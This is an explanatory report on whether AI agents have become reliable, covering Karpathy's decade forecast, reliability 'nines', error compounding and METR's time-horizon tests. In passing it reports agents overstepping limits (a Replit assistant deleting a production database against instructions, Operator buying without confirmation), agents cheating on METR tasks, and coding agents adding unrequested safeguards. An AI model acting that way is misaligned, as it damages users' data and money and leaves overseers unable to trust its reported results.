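# AI agent reliability and the forecasts that put it a decade or more away

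## The forecasts in dispute and what counts as a reliable agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to finish a task. A chatbot answers a question and stops. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, it will read the files, change the code, run the tests, and try again if they fail. Companies sell agents for coding, customer service, finance and sales.

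In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led self-driving at Tesla, said that agents did not work and that fixing them would take about a decade. In surveys, AI researchers have put broader kinds of automation several decades away. Agents have improved quickly since Karpathy's forecast. In March 2026 he said that he had hardly typed a line of code since December (Fortune, 2026), and he has since joined an AI company. This report asks whether agents have become reliable, meaning both capable and dependable without constant checking, and whether the evidence justifies revising the forecasts. Much of the testimony comes from people with a commercial stake in the technology, so the report also has to distinguish real gains from changes in how they talk about it.

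The evidence supports moving some of the dates more confidently than others. Agents already give dependable help in coding, where a person or a set of tests checks the output, so the claim that they do not work is out of date. On bounded tasks that nobody checks, the gains are uneven because success rates have risen faster than consistency. Agents cannot yet take over a whole job. The pace of progress is a reason to expect this earlier than Karpathy forecast in 2025, but how much earlier is hard to say, because most of the available measurements cover what agents can do and far fewer cover how dependably they do it.

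### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how dependably the agent does what it can do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency (performing repeatably), robustness (performing under small changes), predictability (giving warning when it may fail) and safety (avoiding severe harm). This definition comes from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers must certify a system before anyone depends on it.

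An average success rate misses the first part. Suppose two agents each complete 50% of a set of tasks. The steady one completes the same half on every run, while the erratic one has an even chance of completing each task on each run. Their averages are identical, but only the steady agent's owner soon learns which tasks to hand over. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times, taking the success rate p on that task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0. An agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

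They measure robustness by dividing the success rate under some disturbance by the ordinary success rate. The disturbance may be a tool that times out, a database that returns its columns in a new order, or a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability depends partly on calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To score safety, which they define narrowly, they multiply the chance that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach and subtract the result from one. They leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would look fine in an average.

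Rabanser and colleagues cite two such failures. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both agents had looked capable in their makers' own assessments.

### Nines, and what supervision changes

Engineers measure reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, one that succeeds 99% of the time has two, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. In 1,000 tasks, these systems would fail 100 times, 10 times and once, respectively. Each additional nine eliminates 90% of the remaining failures, but the later gains are barely visible on a chart of average success rates.

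How many nines a user needs depends on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect (supervised use) or nobody does (unattended use). Suppose a task takes a person H hours, checking the agent's attempt takes C hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the check catches every failure and the person then redoes the work, the expected time is C + (1 − p)H, which is less than H whenever C is less than pH. So an agent with a 70% success rate, well short of a single nine, still saves 45% of the time on a task where checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work.

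If nobody checks the agent's work and each failure causes damage D, also measured in hours, the agent is worth using only while the expected damage, (1 − p)D, is less than the H hours of labour it saves. This requires a success rate p above 1 − H/D. If the damage from a failure is ten times the labour saved, the agent breaks even at 90% (one nine). If it is a thousand times the labour saved, the agent breaks even at 99.9% (three nines). No single success rate therefore makes an agent reliable enough for every use, and the same agent can be worth using for drafting but too dangerous for a payments system.

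Coacci (2025), in *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, describes an agent that the consultancy McKinsey built to watch an inbox for project proposals. Although a person must check the agent's output, the time to review a proposal fell from 20 days to two. Coacci gives no error rate, but a fairly high one would be acceptable because a person checks the work.

The arithmetic overstates the benefit of supervision because it assumes that checking takes little effort and catches every error. Tests make that nearly true for some code, but it may be far from true for a long and unfamiliar program, where C rises towards H. Calibration helps because a person can concentrate on the cases the agent flags as doubtful. Karpathy asked for roughly this in a post after his interview, which Coacci quotes. He wanted agents to make fewer assumptions and to ask when unsure, and did not want to "just get served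 mountains of code that I'm told works".

### What Karpathy predicted

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview published on 17 October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why he spoke of a decade of agents when others spoke of a year. Karpathy said he was reacting to over-prediction in the industry. He used Claude and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, every day and found them extremely impressive. But the agent he had in mind was "almost like an employee or an intern" whom a person would take on as a colleague. He said Patel did not give his employees' work to Claude or Codex because the agents "just don't work".

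Karpathy said the models lacked intelligence and were not multimodal enough, meaning that they handled text much better than images, sound or video. He also said they could not do computer use, which is operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and had no continual learning, so an agent told something today would not remember it tomorrow. He contrasted this with sleep, during which he thinks a person distils the day's experience into lasting memory. A language model has no such phase and starts every session from the same place.

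Most of that list concerns capability. Karpathy made the argument about reliability much later in the conversation, when Patel asked why self-driving had taken so long. He recalled that a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself in a 1986 demonstration, and that a Waymo car drove him around Palo Alto without a fault in about 2014. He thought then that the problem was nearly solved, but more than ten years later he did not consider it finished. He argued that when failure has serious consequences, turning a demonstration into a product takes a long time, a process he called a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each additional nine takes the same amount of work. During his five years at Tesla, the team got through perhaps two or three. He put serious software in the same category as driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data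 of millions of people.

Patel also asked Karpathy why he chose a decade rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy answered that he had spent about 15 years watching predictions in the field succeed and fail, that the problems looked tractable but difficult, and that when he averaged it out "it just feels like a decade to me". He presented the forecast as intuition and did not base it on a model or measured trend. At Tesla's pace, a decade would add four to six nines of reliability, which is consistent with his forecast, but he did not give that calculation as his reason.

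Patel objected to the analogy with self-driving cars. He argued that much of their development time went to basic perception and common sense, which language models already have, so putting an agent into a new line of work might resemble moving a working car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models already had so much of what they needed, since they were still fallible and had gaps to fill. He granted, though, that software spreads far more easily than anything that operates in the physical world.

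A deeper disagreement is about pace. Asked what AI would look like in ten years, Karpathy reasoned from how much had changed in the previous ten. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought it rather crazy to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble 2015 to 2025, given the growth in investment and the help that AI already gives to AI research. Karpathy's premise that each additional nine of reliability takes a constant amount of work is compatible with faster progress, because more money, more researchers and better tools could get the same work done in fewer years.

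Karpathy's forecast also rested on his experience with that autumn's agents, which is the part of his case most vulnerable to the next model release. He had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small ChatGPT-like system from start to finish, and the agents had been little use. He had replaced a standard component for coordinating eight processors with his own routine, and they kept trying to put the standard one back. They also added needless safeguards and called outdated functions. They did better on routine code. They were also more useful when he rewrote one part in Rust, a programming language he barely knew, because he had tests and a version he fully understood to compare against. Karpathy agreed with Patel that the agents' weakness on unfamiliar code was one reason for his longer timeline, since AI research consists largely of writing code that nobody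 has written before.

The interview drew a lot of attention, and Karpathy followed it with posts on X. In a post that FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) dates to 18 October, he called his timelines 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI house party, but still quite optimistic compared with "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". Zvi pointed out that if ten years is 5 to 10 times the party's estimate, the partygoers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) in one or two years. Roytburg reported in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (2025) that Karpathy wrote in another post that ten years should count as a very bullish timeline for AGI.

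By then the discussion had moved from agents to AGI, which Karpathy defines as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better, a higher bar than an intern. Part of the disagreement was over the word "agent". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noticed that Karpathy's definition differed from his own; he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. Zvi found a decade absurdly long for useful agents but less so for full AGI, and wondered whether Karpathy's kind of agent would essentially have to be AGI. The transcript does not resolve this, and the decade forecast applies to something between a competent intern and a system that can do any job.

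### One year, one decade, several decades

Karpathy said one decade. "Decades" comes from surveys about much broader milestones, including a 2026 survey of an expert panel. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the largest of the earlier surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Both questions concerned feasibility, and respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

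These dates are less certain than they look. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close, yet the forecasts for the two are almost 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The date for every task also depended on how the question was worded. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The combined date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey conducted only one year before. Respondents expected narrower work much sooner, giving at least even odds that an AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, so the survey does not support the view that useful coding agents are decades away.

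Executives at the other extreme called 2025 the year of agents. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in his January 2025 post *Reflections* that the company believed the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, had said around the company's 2024 developer day that agentic systems would "finally hit the mainstream" in 2025, according to OODA Loop. Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) reports that he promised at Davos that ChatGPT would soon do chores such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. Roytburg notes that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also used the phrase "year of AI agents".

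All of these people sell agents or the chips that run them. Their claims are also hard to judge, because nobody gave a success rate or said who would check the work. The Information reported after Karpathy's interview that the promise of truly autonomous agents was still unfulfilled and that technology leaders were telling customers to expect less. Zvi thought the slogan was premature and defensible only for coding.

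| Who, and when | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, survey of autumn 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2047 for tasks, by 2116 for occupations |
| Altman, January 2025 | First agents "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | 2025, as something that "may" happen |
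| Weil in Axios, January 2025 | ChatGPT does things in the real world for its users, with forms and reservations to follow soon | 2025 |
| Karpathy in Patel, October 2025 | An agent that one would hire like an employee or intern | About a decade, so around 2035 |

### Three thresholds

The milestones in the table differ far more than the dates do. Altman's could come true with agents whose every output a person reviews, and coding is where that was likeliest to happen first. Weil's chores are small, but the point of handing over a restaurant booking is that one does not have to watch it being made. Karpathy's intern must cope with whatever the job brings. That gives three thresholds, which the rest of the discussion uses:

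- (a) Dependable help under supervision in coding. A person or a set of tests checks the code before anyone relies on it, and the agent saves time even after counting the checks and the discarded attempts.
- (b) Unattended work on bounded tasks. The task has a clear end and a limited set of tools, and the result takes effect without review. The number of nines required depends on what a failure costs.
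- (c) An agent that can replace an employee across a job. It handles the unforeseen, learns the work as it goes, and knows when to ask.

Both of the survey's milestones are more demanding than (c), because they cover every task or occupation, including physical work, and require the machine to be cheaper as well as better than a human.

An agent can pass one threshold and still be far from the next. Karpathy's example was radiology. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that the profession would disappear, and computer vision did become very good at reading scans, but the number of radiologists kept growing because the job also involves patients and a lot of messy context. For simpler work, such as a call centre's, Karpathy told Patel that he expected a sliding scale, with AI systems handling 80% of the volume and passing the rest to people, each of whom would oversee a team of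 perhaps five AIs. Most calls would then have crossed (b), but the job as a whole would not have reached (c).

Supervision can also be hard to see from outside. Karpathy said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system, but he suspected that remote staff were involved in running its driverless cars more often than passengers realised. "We haven't actually removed the person," he said; the person had moved out of sight. A company could likewise report that its agents work unattended while unseen staff supervise them, so an agent that appears to have crossed (b) may still depend on people to catch its mistakes.

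## How small error rates add up over long tasks

Karpathy described his estimate of a decade as a feeling, but simple arithmetic also gives a reason to expect a long wait. One uncorrected mistake can spoil a long task, so an error rate that hardly matters over ten steps can make a thousand-step task almost certain to fail.

### Independent steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes an n-step task with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete that task 99% of the time, it would need about 99.99% accuracy per step.

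The same formula also shows that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve it for length and find that an agent with per-step accuracy p reaches a success rate s on tasks of up to ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With s at 50%, an agent that is right 99% of the time per step can manage 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can manage 693. On a test of single steps, the two agents differ by less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress appear to slow down while the length of the tasks agents can finish grows exponentially.

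### The half-life model

A step has no natural size, which makes p^n hard to apply to a real agent. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, instead measured a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of that time, however much of the task it has already done. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/T), where T is its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. T is like the half-life of a radioactive element, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

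The model uses an agent's measured half-life, T, to predict the length of task the agent can complete at any given success rate. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 T, the 90% horizon about T/7 and the 99% horizon about T/69. Each additional nine, as in 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. An agent with a half-life of one hour would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person 52 seconds or less.

Ord checked the idea against data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks and then runs agents on the same tasks. His curve fitted roughly as well as METR's and needed one parameter instead of two, although he made no formal comparison. It predicted that an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was about a quarter, at 15 minutes compared with 59. Ord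 thought this difference was within the margin of error. But in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so agents seem to fail short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies.

In Ord's model, cutting the failure rate on a given task by a factor of ten, which adds one nine of reliability, takes about 3.3 doublings of T. That is about two years at the seven-month doubling time METR had reported. Ord calculated that if an agent can complete tasks of some length half the time today, its successors will complete them 90% of the time in about two years, 99% in about four and 99.9% in about six. A decade at that rate would bring five nines. Tesla's pace would bring four to six, so Ord's model and Karpathy's experience imply a similar wait, though they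 are based on different evidence.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, have since reported a faster doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, each nine would take one year, and a decade would bring ten of them. A ten-year forecast based on this reasoning would shrink to roughly five years, provided that the faster pace lasts and that doublings turn into nines in this way.

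### The march of nines on the road

Karpathy's claim that each further nine takes about as much work as the last came from self-driving, which has a long enough record to check the claim roughly. Early progress was fast. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entry covered less than eight miles of a roughly 140-mile course. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

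Later progress was slower. California requires companies to report how often a test driver has to take over from the software. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, reported roughly 1,200 miles between takeovers in 2015, 11,000 in 2018 and 30,000 in 2020. That is about one nine in three years and a little under half a nine in the next two, a fairly steady pace but slower than the two or three nines in five years that Karpathy recalled from Tesla. The figure then fell to about 8,000 miles in 2021, as Waymo expanded its testing in San Francisco. Going by these numbers, moving to a new city, as in Patel's analogy, can reduce reliability by half a nine. The figures are a crude measure, though, because each company decided which takeovers to count and the mix of roads kept changing.

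Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about six years after Karpathy's faultless ride. By 2025 it was operating in several cities. Its researchers reported that year that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Waymo was studying its own product, but the study is much better evidence than a demonstration.

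Rare failures take a long time to measure as well as to fix. About 1.3 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers avoid a fatal crash with nearly eight nines of reliability per mile. Human drivers would have caused fewer than one death on average over 56.7 million miles, so the self-driving cars' record over that distance is too short to show whether they cause fewer deaths.

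The comparison supports Karpathy's point about the long gap between an impressive demonstration and a service that runs without a driver. It is a weaker guide to how long agents will take to become reliable. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The developer can run those attempts in parallel and in a sandbox, where mistakes injure nobody. However, a self-driving car only has to drive, while an agent's tasks vary so much that 3,000 successes at one task may reveal little about how reliably it does another.

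### Converting doublings into nines

We estimate below how long agents would need to reach three nines, a failure rate of 0.1%, on tasks that take a skilled person one hour. We start from a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the highest that Kinniment and colleagues reported for a public model. We use their 3.6 months as the fast doubling time. The slow one is 7 months, based on the 196 days that METR (2026) measured over the whole record since GPT-2.

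Under the half-life model, the agent now fails about 2.5% of one-hour tasks (1 − 2^(−1/27)). To cut that to 0.1%, its horizon would have to double 4.7 times, to about 693 hours.

METR instead fits a logistic curve, in which the success rate is 1/(1 + (t/T)^β), where t is the task length, T is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer (METR, 2026). METR's first published horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.81. With that β and a 27-hour 50% horizon, an agent fails about 6% of one-hour tasks, and its horizon would have to double 7.5 times to reduce that to 0.1%.

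A third possibility comes from a blog post by Hamilton (2026), who refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. The success rate is 2^(−(t/T)^k). If k is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. If k is below 1, the agent's risk of failing is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and the table uses 0.6.

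| Curve | Failures on a one-hour task now | 50% horizon needed for 0.1% | Doublings | Months at 3.6 each | Months at 7 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 2.5% | 693 hours | 4.7 | 17 | 33 |
| Logistic, β = 0.81 | 6% | about 4,800 hours | 7.5 | 27 | 52 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9% | about 54,000 hours | 11 | 40 | 77 |

The wait ranges from under a year and a half to more than six years, and more of that spread comes from the choice of curve than from the doubling time. The slope also matters a lot, even within one kind of curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's runs of GPT-5 and got a β of 1.11. With that slope, the logistic curve gives 2.5% failures now and 4.2 doublings to go, almost the same as the half-life model. Errors in the horizon itself matter much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated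 that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or between four and eight months.

Nobody has tested any of these curves at a 99.9% success rate. Most of the data are at middling success rates, where the curves nearly coincide. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven, and thought it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell them apart at very low failure rates. METR publishes no 99% horizon. METR (2026) estimated that measuring one would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored, whereas its whole suite had about 230 tasks.

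Models may also have a minimum failure rate that longer horizons do not lower. METR noticed that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, a pattern that a logistic curve fits poorly. One alternative it tried caps the success rate at 99.5%, drawing on research into how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. If such a cap exists, no number of doublings in the time horizon will bring the failure rate down to 0.1%.

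Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and count the same in a forecast based on doublings.

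At 2,000 working hours a year, the required horizon of 54,000 hours is a 27-year project. To make agents dependable on hour-long tasks, developers would surely find out why agents fail at them and fix the causes, rather than first give agents an even chance of completing 27 years of work. So the table is better evidence that a 50% horizon is a poor measure of high reliability than of when agents will reach it.

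### Mistakes that agents repair

The calculations above assume that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it still makes an error on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it finishes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, up from 37%. Repair raises the agent's reliability per step from 99% to 99.9%, even though it gets no more steps right the first time. Coding suits this kind of repair because a failing test exposes the error.

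Agents seem to be getting better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by a later model, and found that the later model adapted much more readily after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed. People may still be better at it. Ord noticed that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Hamilton estimated k at 0.37 for humans, well below the figure for any leading model, which would mean that a person who gets through the start of a task rarely fails later.

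In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a February 2026 post, Ord gave up the constant failure rate because those results put k below 1 for every model. If failures are concentrated near the start, an agent with a given 50% horizon is less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model implies. Ord noted that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the logistic curve gives, and called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

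An agent's average failure rate can appear to fall as tasks get longer even if the rate is constant within each task and the agent never corrects an error. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and the agent's chance of success on them halves with each hour of task length. The other half are easy, and its chance of success on them halves every ten hours. The agent passes about 72% of one-hour tasks. If a single constant failure rate applied to all tasks, it would pass about 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it actually passes 25%, nearly all of them easy. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proved that a success curve like METR's cannot rule out even a failure rate that rises during a task.

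Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to study whether the failure rate changes as a task goes on. If the rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once. If it falls, passing the two-hour task is more likely, because failure is less likely in the second hour than in the first. By Zhao's median estimate from METR's newer data, passing a one-hour task twice is about as likely as passing a 95-minute task once, which suggests a rising rate. No model showed clear signs of a falling rate.

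The evidence for a rise is fragile, however. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models in the newer data showed a clear rise. Runs that share infrastructure could also create a false appearance of a rise. Even a real rise might mean only that human time understates how hard longer tasks are for agents. To settle the question, someone would have to run the same task at several lengths.

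In an artificial task, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and its accuracy on individual turns also got worse as the run went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, and this happened with larger models too.

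Models that reason before they answer did not become more error-prone after earlier mistakes. When they had to carry out many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. At a constant error rate, a model must get about 99.97% of steps right to have an even chance of completing 2,100. Earlier errors may therefore be less of a danger to today's agents, which mostly run on reasoning models, though the test involved adding up numbers from a list, which is very different from office work.

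*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) is more pessimistic, reporting that the failure rate accelerates over long tasks and that success can collapse within 16 steps when an agent directs itself. However, its projections are hard to reconcile with the simple model of multiplying per-step success rates. It gives an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%.

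### Tasks that always fail, and failures with one cause

Many failures recur on every attempt, although the half-life model treats failure as chance and so implies that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time, and ten would almost guarantee one. With a third of the tasks out of reach, more attempts cannot raise the share of tasks the agent completes above about two-thirds.

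On the tasks it always passes or always fails, GPT-5 behaves like the steady agent described earlier, so its owner can learn which tasks to hand over. To become more reliable on the tasks it always fails, it needs a skill or tool it lacks, and a lower error rate per step would help little.

Failures can also share a cause, in which case they aren't independent and p^n can greatly underestimate the chance that an agent completes a single long task. For example, if a task has 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the agent completes the whole task 37% of the time. If the failures all happen on the one day in a hundred when a database is down, it completes the task 99% of the time.

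The same database failure is worse for a company running 1,000 tasks at once. With independent failures at a rate of 1%, it would lose about ten tasks a day, which its staff could plan for, but with a shared cause it would lose all 1,000 on one day in a hundred and none on the others. Shared causes also make redundancy, the usual engineering remedy, less effective. Three independent agents that are each right 95% of the time reach about 99.3% by majority vote. If the three are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, such as misreading an ambiguous instruction in the same way, the vote can't correct them and accuracy stays at 95%.

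## Tests that time how long a task agents can finish

The time horizons in the calculations above come from METR's tests, which many people in the field treat as the main evidence that agents are improving. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called them the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. People who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The tests mostly measure success on self-contained software tasks and are better evidence of capability than of reliability.

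### From timed tasks to a curve

METR begins with a suite of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228. Each task has written instructions, a computer environment to work in and a program that scores the result. The tasks range from looking up a fact to completing projects that take a professional more than 16 hours.

METR pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. As Fithian explains, METR typically collects about four attempts at a task, keeps the successful ones and takes the geometric mean of their times. If the successful attempts took one hour and four hours, for example, the task would count as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid set of times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

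Next, METR runs the agent six times on every task, with limits on time and how much text it can process. Each run counts as a success or a failure. METR then uses software and human reviewers to check for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescores them where necessary.

METR fits the logistic curve described earlier to these results, with T as the 50% horizon and β as the slope. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one type of puzzle does not dominate. The 80% horizon is T divided by 4^(1/β), which is roughly T/5.5 at the slope given earlier for GPT-5.

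Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Fithian points out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth on the chart comes from the data rather than from the method.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours. Agents are usually several times faster when they succeed. The person in the comparison is a newcomer, like a freelance contractor or someone in their first week, so an employee who already knows the project might finish METR's two-hour task much sooner. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

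### The first suite, and the limits of the second

When METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* in March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. By the end of that year, models were succeeding on most of the tasks in the suite. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated how long the others take.

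Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives horizons from METR's data file for models released between November 2025 and April 2026. We calculated the last two columns of the table below from those figures.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio of the two | Implied failures on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 | 23% |
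| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 | 9% |

METR described the early Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything longer. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In April 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee had already suggested in the subtitle of *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

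Cheating has also made the results harder to interpret. In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. In an earlier risk report, it judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes it reviewed on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Cheating also makes agents less reliable in use, because somebody who leaves an agent unattended has no team of reviewers and would be left with a wrong result that looks finished.

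The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace of progress. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Errors in the human times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts, for tasks with few attempts and for tasks that no human had completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time could be wrong.

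Evidence from outside METR's suite also points to faster progress. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

### The November 2026 update

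METR's update of 20 November 2026 added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. On the tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found the 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time used in the previous section. They also found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

Some reports overstated the update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats The Information's statement that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But 27 hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, and the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length. Faisal also notes that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

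The new doubling time is about 110 days. The fit to the previous suite gave 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. The two results are compatible, so the new figure is not, on its own, a sign that progress sped up during 2026.

The horizons from the two suites are harder to reconcile. The early Mythos Preview had a horizon of 17.4 hours in the spring, and by November the best public model had reached 27 hours. That is an increase of about 55% in more than six months, whereas a 3.6-month doubling time would have more than tripled the figure. Most likely, the new tasks are harder for their length, or METR estimated their human times differently. The wide interval around the Mythos figure could also explain some of the discrepancy. Either way, it is better to compare models within one suite than to combine figures from both.

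### Tasks that call for judgment

METR also tested work that no program can score. Developers have made models much better at coding and maths through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer passes a check. This training is harder when success is vague or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. That difficulty matters for whether AI can automate AI research, which METR examines in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

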